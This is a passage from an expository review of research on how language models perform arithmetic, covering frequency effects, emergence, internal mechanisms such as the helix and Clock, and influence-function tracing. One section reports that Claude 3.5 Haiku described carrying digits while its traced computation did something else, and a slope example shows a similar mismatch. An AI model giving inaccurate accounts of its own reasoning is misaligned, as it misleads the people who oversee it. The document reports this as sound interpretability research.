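OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training text, so outsiders could not repeat the search. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) instead studied three models from EleutherAI, which publishes both its models and their training text. The models were trained on the Pile, 800 gigabytes of mostly English documents from 22 academic and professional sources. The largest, GPT-J, had 6 billion weights.

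The researchers counted how often every whole number of up to six digits occurs in the Pile, and how often two terms occur within five words of each other. They then asked the models to add and multiply, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they compared its frequency in the Pile with the model's average accuracy on problems that started with it. Their main measure was the performance gap:

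Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10 percent − accuracy on the least frequent 10 percent

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 percent of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems with the most common first numbers than on those with the rarest, so it must have got at least 77.6 percent of the common ones right and at most 22.4 percent of the rare ones. When the researchers instead ranked problems by how often the first number and the answer occurred near each other, the gap was 89.9 points. Some conversions between units of time had similar gaps, but converting decades to years did not. GPT-J converted decades perfectly with 16 examples, perhaps because it only has to add a zero.

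For addition, the gap in accuracy between common and rare first numbers was much smaller, at 15 to 17 points however many examples the prompt contained. With two examples, GPT-J got 88.2 percent of the sums right. If it was nearly perfect on the most common numbers, it was still right about five times in six on the rarest. With no examples, it got only 1.6 percent right, an extreme case of a base model having an ability that a plain question doesn't bring out.

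Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on those two numbers differed by more than 20 percentage points. They also consider it insufficient to search the training data for GPT-3's test problems, since accuracy varies with the frequency of even a single number. A model's accuracy on a problem that never appeared in its training data may still depend on how often the parts of that problem did.

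A correlation can't show that frequency causes the difference, and the researchers explicitly make no such claim. The most likely confounder is difficulty. Small and round numbers are common in text, and they are also easier to multiply by. For example, 10 times 37 needs no carrying, while 87 times 37 needs several steps. A model with a general but error-prone method would therefore also do better on common numbers. Difficulty explains the difference between 23 and 24 less well, because they are almost the same size, but that is only one pair. A better test would be to train models on texts that differ only in how often certain numbers occur.

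GPT-J's accuracy of 36 percent on multiplication had already ruled out an exact method that works equally well on all numbers, and the results confirm this. They are more informative about addition, where high overall accuracy could have hidden a dependence on familiar numbers. They show a modest dependence over the range tested. Even the "rare" numbers in the study occur millions of times in the Pile, so the study can't show how GPT-J handles truly rare numbers.

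### Did the ability appear suddenly?

OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3. The six smallest, with up to 6.7 billion weights, all got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right when given 50 examples. The next one, with 13 billion, got 8.4 percent, and the largest got about 80 percent. Some researchers called such abilities "emergent", meaning that smaller models lack them and that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' results. If abilities appear this way, a developer can't know what the next model will be able to do.

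Other researchers replied that all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump by itself. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p³. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over four models, their scores are about 1, 6, 22 and 51 percent. With five digits, the scores are about 0.03, 1, 8 and 33 percent. Although p rises by the same amount each time, the first two models seem unable to add when only complete answers count.

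By the same formula, GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition correspond to an accuracy per digit of roughly 21 percent at 6.7 billion weights, 44 percent at 13 billion and 93 percent at 175 billion. The 13-billion version is about twice the size of the one below it, while the full model is more than 13 times as large again, or nearly four doublings. Accuracy per digit rose by about 24 percentage points per doubling between 6.7 billion and 13 billion weights, and by about 13 points per doubling after that. By this measure, accuracy didn't jump suddenly at the largest size, although growth has to slow down as accuracy approaches 100 percent. The calculation is crude, because carries make the digits depend on one another and about half the answers have four digits. Brown and colleagues scored only whole answers, so their results can't confirm it.

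Partial credit doesn't settle whether the ability appears abruptly either. Someone who needs the total of an invoice gains little from having two of its three digits right, so the jump in fully correct answers is real for practical purposes. A gradual rise in accuracy per digit can also hide a change of method. A model could first learn shortcuts, such as one that gets only the last digit right, and much later learn to carry. Its accuracy per digit would rise throughout, even if the ability to carry appeared abruptly. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether its method changed.

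The size at which models learn to add also varies. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, got 88.2 percent of its additions right with two examples, while the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 got 11.9 percent of two-digit additions right with fifty. GPT-J's problems were slightly easier, since the second number never exceeded 50, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-J was also trained on different text, the Pile, whose academic sources may contain more arithmetic. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that accuracy at different sizes within one family of models is a poor guide to the size that addition requires.

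### Arithmetic without written steps since 2025

GPT-3's failures on four-digit sums are not evidence about current models. Most current systems can write out long calculations or call a calculator, so their usual scores don't show how well they calculate without doing either. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, which first appeared in October 2025. They gave 500 problems of each kind, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, to eight leading models from 2025. They told the models not to use tools or show their steps, and ran seven of them with their reasoning mode off or at its minimum.

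In those settings, the seven models got between 50.0 and 82.2 percent of the additions and subtractions exactly right, but only between 13.6 and 23.2 percent of the multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76.6 percent on addition and subtraction and 14.2 percent on multiplication, using about 21 tokens per problem, little more than the answer. With its reasoning setting at maximum, it scored 98.4 and 97.8 percent, but used an average of almost 9,000 tokens per multiplication.

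Some of the scores may overstate how well the models do arithmetic without writing out steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest in addition, produced about 100 tokens per problem even at its minimum setting. Kimi K2, which scored highest in multiplication, produced 78 tokens there, compared with 13 in addition. Both may have written out some steps. Without these two models, the best scores are 76.6 percent in addition and 20.2 percent in multiplication. Kreitner and colleagues also could not verify that the proprietary models used no tools, so they treat those results as upper bounds.

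The researchers also scored how close each answer came, which an exact-match score doesn't show. This score was roughly the share of significant digits that were right before the first error. GPT-5 averaged 30.9 percent on multiplication. Since exact answers count as 100 percent, its wrong answers must have been right to about three digits on average. On addition problems, its wrong answers were right to about eleven digits. So without reasoning steps, GPT-5 could estimate the size of a product but rarely calculate it exactly, while its sums were usually either correct or wrong only in the later digits.

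These results can't be compared directly with GPT-3's, because a model that fails on 15-digit products may have no trouble with the two-digit ones that GPT-3 usually got wrong. The models also appear to be post-trained. Kreitner and colleagues don't describe any of them as base models, and they relied on reasoning settings and on instructions to answer in a fixed format, which base models don't reliably follow. The scores therefore show what finished 2025 products could do in one go, and training on next-word prediction alone may not account for them. They also don't cover models released in 2026.

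Another experiment in the study, more informative about prediction itself, varied how the tokeniser split numbers. The researchers trained small transformers, with 117 million weights each, to predict the answers to number problems. A standard tokeniser splits numbers into chunks from left to right, so 234 may be one token while 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and the units, tens and hundreds no longer line up. With such a tokeniser, the model got 92.6 percent of additions and 29.0 percent of multiplications exactly right. With one token per digit, the figures were 96.2 and 78.4 percent.

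The researchers' own method, BitTokens, represents each number as a single token built from its binary form, and raised multiplication accuracy to 97.8 percent. But it also changes how the model outputs numbers and how the loss scores them. The comparison with single digits, in which multiplication accuracy more than doubled, is better evidence about ordinary next-token prediction because the objective stayed the same.

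The smallest version of GPT-3 had 125 million weights, slightly more than these models, and got 2 percent of two-digit additions right. Too few weights can't be the reason, since a smaller network can learn to add much longer numbers by predicting tokens. The training text probably explains most of the difference. Kreitner and colleagues generated 30 million training problems of each kind and introduced the harder operations gradually, starting with easy cases. Without this schedule, the single-digit model's partial-credit score on multiplication fell from 89 to 48 percent. Internet text has no such schedule, and most of it isn't arithmetic.

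## How a language model adds two numbers

A model that completes "36 + 59 =" with 95 might have memorised the answer. It might also use the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, or a method that isn't taught in school. GPT-3's scores made pure memorisation unlikely but didn't show which method it used. Researchers have since looked inside several models, and for short numbers, most of the evidence suggests that the models roughly estimate the whole sum and, in parallel, calculate its last digit exactly.

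### Layers, attention and MLPs

Researchers call the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token a vector. In GPT-J it has 4,096 entries, and each of the 28 layers adds to it twice:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention copies information from one token's vector to another's, through several "heads" that work in parallel. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token's vector at a time. It computes thousands of weighted sums of the vector's entries, puts each sum through a non-linear function and adds the results back into the vector. Each weighted sum, together with its non-linear function, is called a neuron. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

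Given "36 + 59 =", the model predicts the answer from the vector at the equals sign, which at first contains no information about 36 or 59. Attention has to move information about both numbers to that position, and the model has to combine it.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each number and each answer was a single token. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

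The researchers began with GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360, taken after the first layer, and found two kinds of pattern. Along one direction, the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost on a straight line, in order. Other parts of the vectors repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so 36 resembles 46 and 56 in some respects and all the even numbers in others. They found these repetitions with Fourier analysis, which breaks a sequence down into waves of different periods.

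A cosine and a sine together give a point on a circle, so a number a has one position on a circle of period 10, another on a circle of period 5, and so on. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore approximated the vector for a as

vector(a) ≈ C · B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C holds coefficients fitted by regression. The researchers included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. A circle combined with a line gives a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is a step further round and a step higher up. Four circles that share one line give what the researchers call a generalised helix, which uses nine quantities to stand in for 4,096.

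The helix could fit the vectors well without the model using it, so the researchers tested whether GPT-J relies on it when adding. They ran the model on one sum, say 14 + 59, but replaced its vector for 14 with the helix's approximation of the vector for 36. If the helix contains what the model needs, the logit of 95, the sum of 36 and 59, should rise. At the best layer, the logit of the new answer rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real vector. Approximations using the nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and those using a ninth-degree polynomial by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Deleting the helix from the vectors did about as much damage as deleting the vectors entirely. This is good evidence that GPT-J depends on the helix's nine quantities when it adds.

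### The Clock

On a circle of period T, a number a sits at the angle 360° × a/T. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as one adds hours on a clock face. For this reason the method goes by the name "Clock", which other researchers had given it in much smaller networks. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
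| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

But the model's vectors contain cosines and sines, not angles, and simply adding those gives the wrong result. The cosines of 216° and 324° are −0.809 and 0.809, which add up to 0, while the cosine of 540° is −1. The correct rule requires multiplication:

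cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Both sines are −0.588, so the right-hand side is −0.654 − 0.346 = −1. The matching rule for sines, sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y, gives 0. A cosine of −1 and a sine of 0 give the point at 180°, which stands for a last digit of 5.

This method has no carrying step. The circle of period 10 drops the extra ten when the angle passes 360°, and the circle of period 100 includes it because it encodes the whole number rather than the tens digit. The large circle is less precise, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the small one. An error of 10° would leave the last digit unchanged but shift the answer on the large circle by almost three. The large circle also puts 95 and 195 in the same place, so the model needs the straight line to tell them apart.

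In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. Twenty of the 448 heads produced 84 percent of the heads' total effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs produced 95 percent of the MLPs' total effect.

The network could add numbers using only the line, by adding distances, but it would make many more mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this method with a line they had fitted to GPT-J's vectors. The line fit the vectors closely, with an R² of 0.997, but for sums up to 100 the method got fewer than 20 percent right, while GPT-J got more than 80 percent. On a line with a hundred closely spaced positions, a small error can lead to the wrong number, and the circles give the model several independent checks on the answer.

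### Gaps in the Clock account

The evidence is weakest for the central step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities like the one above, but they couldn't isolate this computation in the model. Small networks can also combine circles in other ways, so finding a helix for the sum doesn't prove that GPT-J used trigonometry to compute it.

The helix is also an incomplete description. GPT-J's vectors change abruptly at 100, as if three-digit numbers had a separate representation, although nearly half the sums in the study have three-digit answers. The helix worked less well than the vectors' nine main directions of variation for multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0, so the vectors must contain something else that these tasks need. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weakest in Llama, the model that adds best. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably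 uses a modified method, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85 instead of 95, and Brown and colleagues took errors of this kind in GPT-3 as a sign of real computation. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 45.7 percent of the time and ten too high 27.9 percent of the time. If forgotten carries caused the low answers, those answers should be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They trace the errors to the wave of period 10, which raises the logits of 85 and 105 along with that of 95, and to a slight general preference for smaller answers. This weakens the case that Brown and colleagues made, because an error that looks like a missed carry can come from a model that doesn't carry at all, though nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this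 is true of GPT-3.

### Estimating and correcting

A year earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had found similar waves in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. After they fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, it got 99.7 percent of unseen sums right. They converted the vector at each layer into a provisional answer. Between layers 20 and 30 this answer was usually wrong but often within ten of the correct sum, and the later layers corrected it. It isn't obvious why a model that looked up stored answers would approach them gradually.

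To find out what the waves do, the researchers filtered them out of the attention and MLP outputs. Fast waves, with periods of about ten or less, can determine the last digit of the answer, while slow waves give its rough size. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering, in percent.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
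| Fast | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The remaining errors fit the explanation well. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, its answers were off by less than six.

The two studies differ on which components do the addition. In GPT-2-XL, attention does most of the last-digit calculation, while in GPT-J the MLPs combine the numbers and attention mainly moves them. The models differ, and Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, so these roles for attention and the MLPs may not generalize. Combining an estimate with a correction does seem to generalize. Zhou and colleagues found that 93 percent of GPT-J's errors without fine-tuning were multiples of ten. They classed all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors the same way, though they could not examine those models' weights.

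### Where the waves come from

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same GPT-2-XL network on the same sums from random weights, with no pretraining. It reached 94.4 percent accuracy and developed no fast waves, and many of its answers were off by one. GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights, reached only 54.0 percent when trained the same way. But when they gave it the pretrained model's starting vectors for tokens, kept those fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100 percent in all five runs. Pretraining on ordinary text had produced representations of numbers that made addition much easier to learn, though the model still learned the method for adding from training on sums.

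Later work by part of the same group corrects this picture. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. Such waves in a model's vectors are therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything about arithmetic. A strong wave of period 10 means that the average vector for numbers ending in 5 differs from the average for those ending in 6, but the vectors within each group may be so spread out that a simple classifier can't tell the groups apart.

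To show that this happens, they trained several networks with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. A linear classifier could identify a number's last digit about 87 percent of the time from the transformer's number vectors. It did no better than guessing with vectors from an LSTM, the older design behind the 2017 sentiment unit, even though the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger. This objection applies to conclusions based only on the waves. It doesn't undermine the experiments in which Zhou and colleagues removed the waves or Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted a helix, because those changes altered the models' answers.

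Fu and colleagues then altered the training text to find out how a transformer learns about last digits. When they replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from another text, breaking the link between a number and the words around it, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87 to about 36 percent. When they allowed only one number token per training sequence, accuracy was about 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Since the second network's training sequences never contained two numbers in digits, it can't have learned last digits from written sums. It must have learned them from the text around numbers, such as the words that tend to go with prices or years. This is transfer in a strict sense, since text without any arithmetic supplied part of what a model needs for addition.

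Their second correction is that networks trained only on sums do develop usable last-digit structure if the numbers are long enough to take up several tokens. When every number is a single token, nothing in "a + b = c" shows that people write numbers in base ten, and what the networks learned varied from run to run. Zhou and colleagues had used single-token numbers, so the missing waves in their GPT-2-XL without pretraining may be due more to the tokens than to a general need for pretraining.

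### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that these models use a "bag of heuristics", a set of separate rules whose order doesn't matter, rather than an algorithm. They examined individual neurons in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning them. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in the smaller Llama is highly active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when an operand falls within a certain range. Each contributes a little, and 158 ends up with the highest total.

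About 200 neurons per layer, in the second half of the layers, were enough for nearly all of the model's performance on each operation. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of these neurons to at least one rule from a list the researchers had drawn up. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training tested, so the rules had not replaced some earlier method, and the final set built up gradually.

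It's unclear how far this conflicts with the Clock. The rule "the answer ends in 5" corresponds to one point on the circle of period 10, and "the answer is between 150 and 180" corresponds to a stretch of a slow wave. Many of the heuristics could therefore be a helix viewed through individual neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves, and these descriptions preserved roughly 75 percent of the real neurons' performance.

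But some of the evidence favours a bag of rules. A neuron for even numbers may respond to most of them and miss a few, which an exact procedure would not do. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model failed had more applicable rules on average, not fewer as they had expected, but the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The model makes these errors when many small contributions don't add up to enough. The researchers acknowledge that their list of rules reflects what people find recognisable. Another list might make the same neurons look more orderly.

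### What Claude does and what it says it does

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They replaced its MLPs with a more readable approximation built from features, each of which activates on a recognisable pattern, and tracked which features activated which others.

Two paths ran in parallel. On the rough path, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activated one for "a sum near 92". On the exact path, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This works as long as the estimate is within about five of the right answer. A larger error would make the answer wrong by exactly ten, which is GPT-J's usual mistake. The exact path depends on something like a very small lookup table of memorised one-digit sums.

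When asked how it had found the answer, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace showed the same two paths as before and none of these steps. People usually explain sums by describing the school method, and a model trained to predict text learns to produce similar explanations. It also learns to add, because adding improves its predictions, but training doesn't require its explanation to match the method it uses. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

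The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text without a plus sign. In an astronomical table, it helped to predict that an observation of about 39 minutes, begun at minute 6, would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year, 1995, because the first volume appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. Claude also used sums as intermediate steps. For (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 would normally favour the answer 9, but the rest of the expression led the model to use them in a multiplication, and it answered 27. GPT-3 had solved only about a fifth of problems of this kind.

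These traces come from a simplified copy of a post-trained model, so they can't show what pretraining alone would have produced. But predicting ordinary text includes tasks like predicting a publication year, which suggests that addition may be useful even in text that contains no written sums. The rarity of written sums therefore may not make addition unimportant in pretraining.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports similar reuse in Llama 3.1-8B. For questions about hours, days and months, the model first adds in base ten, then converts the result to a cycle of 24, 7 or 12. For example, four months after October would be 10 + 4 = 14, which converts to month 2, February. The study isolated 28 neurons involved in the addition, though only in this model.

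### Longer numbers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns numbers that fit into a single token. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on numbers of one to eight digits. Gemma models use one token per digit. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, much as GPT-3's had, and was higher when the longer number came first.

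Sun and colleagues measured which attention heads mattered for each of the 64 combinations of number lengths by copying the heads' outputs from one sum to another. The important heads fell into three groups: one for numbers of equal length, one for sums in which either number had a single digit, and one for all other sums. They conclude that the model switches between algorithms and has not learned a general one.

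The results don't establish this. Attention moves information, and the digits of "4821 + 7" sit in different places from those of "4821 + 7365", so different heads might deliver them to the same calculation. Sun and colleagues assumed that MLPs mainly store facts, so they didn't transplant the MLP outputs, but in GPT-J and Llama the MLPs do most of the adding. They also give four-digit versus eight-digit addition as their main example of a change in method, but their grouping puts the two together when both numbers in a sum have the same length. The fall in accuracy is clearer evidence that Gemma's ability doesn't extend reliably to longer numbers.

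Models that split numbers into groups of three digits have a different difficulty. Fu and colleagues write each group of the answer as

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the matching groups of the two numbers and γᵢ is 0 or 1, the carry from the group to the right. A method that works for numbers up to 999 can handle aᵢ + bᵢ in every group, however long the number is. But the carry depends on whether the groups to the right add up to at least 1,000, and the model writes the leftmost group first. For 412,305 + 287,694, the answer is 699,999. If the second number is larger by one, it is 700,000. To write the first three digits, the model has to tell a right-hand sum of 999 from one of 1,000, and a rough estimate can't do that.

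Work from 2026 suggests that models represent carries, but imprecisely. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied sums of several numbers and found that a model's vectors form clusters, one for each of the ten possible digits of the answer. Within each cluster, the vectors separate according to the incoming carry, and errors are concentrated between clusters. *Close enough?* (2026) describes related findings by other groups. One group found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. Separate circuits are closer to the school method than a circle of period 100 is. Another group found that digits in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits.

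*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that large models don't carry systematically because ordinary training text never forces them to, whereas a small transformer trained on multiplication can learn to represent the carry explicitly. This is plausible because an estimate of the sum is nearly always enough to determine the carry. If two three-digit groups are random, their sum falls within five of 1,000 in only about one problem in a hundred. A model that estimates sums to within five would therefore predict its training text almost as well as one that carries exactly.

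So these models do use algorithms, in that the last-digit calculation works the same way for pairs they have never seen. They combine it with an estimate that is only as accurate as the numbers in ordinary text require. Errors should therefore become gradually more frequent as sums get longer and involve more carries. Adding 15-digit numbers, for example, involves four boundaries between groups of digits, and each adds to the risk of an error. Random test problems also overstate how well a model can carry. A fairer test would use sums like 412,305 + 287,694, where the estimate doesn't help.

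## Which training documents a model draws on when it reasons

Looking inside a model can show how it adds, but to find out which training text it learned the method from, researchers have to trace its answers back to particular documents. If the model retrieves stored answers, the documents that most influence its answer to "(7 − 4) × 7" should contain that calculation or its steps. If it has learned a procedure, documents that work through similar problems with other numbers should have more influence, and the same documents should influence its answers to many questions. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested these possibilities on two models from Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

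### Estimating a document's influence

The direct method would be to remove one document from the training text, train the model again and compare the probabilities it gives to an answer. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function instead estimates, from the finished model, how fast the log-probability of the answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

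I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) for the loss on document x, and f for the log-probability of the answer. ∇ means a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how fast the slope of the overall training loss changes as the weights change.

Counting a document more heavily in training pushes the model's weights in the direction −∇L, which lowers the loss on that document. Multiplying this push by H⁻¹ gives the resulting movement of the weights. They move only a little in directions where the training loss curves sharply, because moving further would worsen predictions on the rest of the text. Multiplying the movement by ∇f gives the change in the answer's log-probability.

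As a made-up example, suppose a model has a single weight. Increasing it lowers the document's loss at a rate of 3 and raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 2, and the curvature is 4. The weight then moves up by 3/4, and the document's influence is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. A document with a negative score makes the answer less likely.

H would have 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent and covers only the MLP weights, not the attention weights.

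The researchers checked whether the scores identify examples that affect accuracy as well as probability. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which involve adding or counting. When they repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 most influential examples, the model got 38 percent of the test questions right, compared with 57 percent when they removed 2,000 at random. This is decent evidence for the method, but a small fine-tuning set is much easier to handle than all the pretraining data.

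### What the most influential documents had in common

The two Cohere models had 7 billion and 35 billion weights and had learned from the same pretraining text. The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions, such as what the tallest mountain is called and how high it is, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model evaluated expressions like (7 − 4) × 7 and found the slope of a line through two points. The larger model did the same slope problems and solved equations like 5x + 21 = 91. For each model, the researchers chose only kinds of problem that it solved at least 80 percent of the time.

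Scoring all of the pretraining text for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers drew six documents from every training batch, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They divided each score by −log p(answer), the information in the answer measured in nats, to compare answers of different lengths.

A document that made the answer to one slope question more likely tended to do the same for other slope questions, even though they used different points. The researchers found such correlations in three of the four combinations of model and task, and the strongest were for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation. To rule out shared wording as the cause, the researchers added control questions like "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?",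 which look similar but need no calculation. These mostly showed no correlation either. Some of the correlation between real slope questions came from the way the model laid out its steps, but most seemed to come from the procedure for calculating a slope.

The researchers then searched each question's 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 percent, for its answer. For factual questions, they found the answer 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, they counted an answer as present even if its steps were spread over several documents, but found only two answers for the smaller model and none for the larger.

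For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search of the sample found documents that contained the answer to a step but ranked outside the top 500. For example, a document containing 5 + 4 = 9, the first step of (5 + 4) × 2, ranked 2,140th for that question.

A document can contain part of a calculation without being influential mainly for that reason. For (5 − 3) × 12, the second most influential document was a page of worked solutions on the order of operations that happened to contain 5 − 3. A model could have retrieved that step from the page. But the same page was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which can't have needed that subtraction.

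Single documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, per nat of answer. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalises from a broad set of documents, but it could also result from memorising very common facts. If ten thousand documents contain 5 − 3 = 2, one more will hardly change the model, even if the model has stored the result. The rankings are better evidence, because documents that state a stored fact should still rank above documents that don't, even when the fact is common. For the question about the tallest mountain, documents that gave Mount Everest's height, which is also a common fact, ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh.

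### From a slope problem to a JavaScript function

In one of the slope questions, the line passed through (93, 28) and (74, 47). The smaller model subtracted the x-coordinates to get −19 and the y-coordinates to get 19. It expressed the ratio as 1/−1, wrote that it would multiply by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", and gave −1 as the answer.

The model gets the right answer by a correct procedure but describes the last step wrongly, much as Claude did in its account of carrying the 1. Multiplying the ratio by −1, as the model describes, would give a slope of 1. It actually moved the minus sign from the bottom of the fraction to the top, which leaves the value unchanged.

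Two of the documents that ranked highly for slope questions show where such a procedure could come from. One contains a JavaScript function that takes two points and, unless the line is vertical, calculates

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

The other is a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is the same formula. Putting the two points into the formula gives (47 − 28) / (74 − 93) = 19 / −19 = −1. The formula determines which numbers to subtract, but neither document supplies the subtractions, so the model needs a separate ability to subtract two-digit numbers.

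Documents that showed how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. The researchers identified 20 such documents by hand, seven with code and 13 with equations. So a few documents that state a general method appeared repeatedly for questions with different numbers.

### The role of code

For reasoning questions, code and sites about it were far more common among the influential documents than in the training text. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, appeared in the top 50 about 50 times as often as chance would predict for the smaller model and 62 times as often for the larger. Further down the rankings, other code was roughly twice as common as expected for reasoning questions and half as common as expected for factual questions.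 Wikipedia was five to six times as common as expected in the top 50 for factual questions.

Code was overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the correct answers more likely and among those that made them less likely. It was also overrepresented for the control questions, which need no reasoning. The rankings therefore show that code has a large effect on answers to mathematical questions, in both directions, but not that adding code improves those answers on balance. Code could plausibly teach models to reason, because a program states each step explicitly and works for any input. Ruis and colleagues point to separate experiments that found code important for reasoning performance, but regard the reason as an open question.

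### How far the result extends

The study examined only a small sample of the pretraining text, so the opposite conclusion is still possible. The models might rely on rare documents that contain the exact calculations, which a random sample could easily miss. Ruis and colleagues reply that the influential documents in the sample were clearly relevant, that the sample did contain many of the answers, and that a model is unlikely to depend on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. This reply is convincing for simple arithmetic but would be less convincing for competition problems, where a rare document might contain the whole solution.

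Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers had instruction-tuned versions write the answers and used the base models to calculate the effect of each pretraining document on those answers. The scores leave out anything the models learned from fine-tuning, which may include setting out numbered steps. They also don't measure how often the base models would have solved the same problems.

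A document's influence did not carry over from one kind of problem to another. Documents that raised the probability of one slope answer tended to raise the probability of other slope answers, but not of answers to the arithmetic questions, even though calculating a slope also requires subtraction. This looks more like a set of separately learned procedures than a single ability to reason. Applying a learned procedure is still much more than retrieving answers. It is also compatible with Razeghi and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends on how common the numbers are, since a model can learn a procedure and still carry it out less reliably on unfamiliar numbers.

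### The order in which mathematical skills appear

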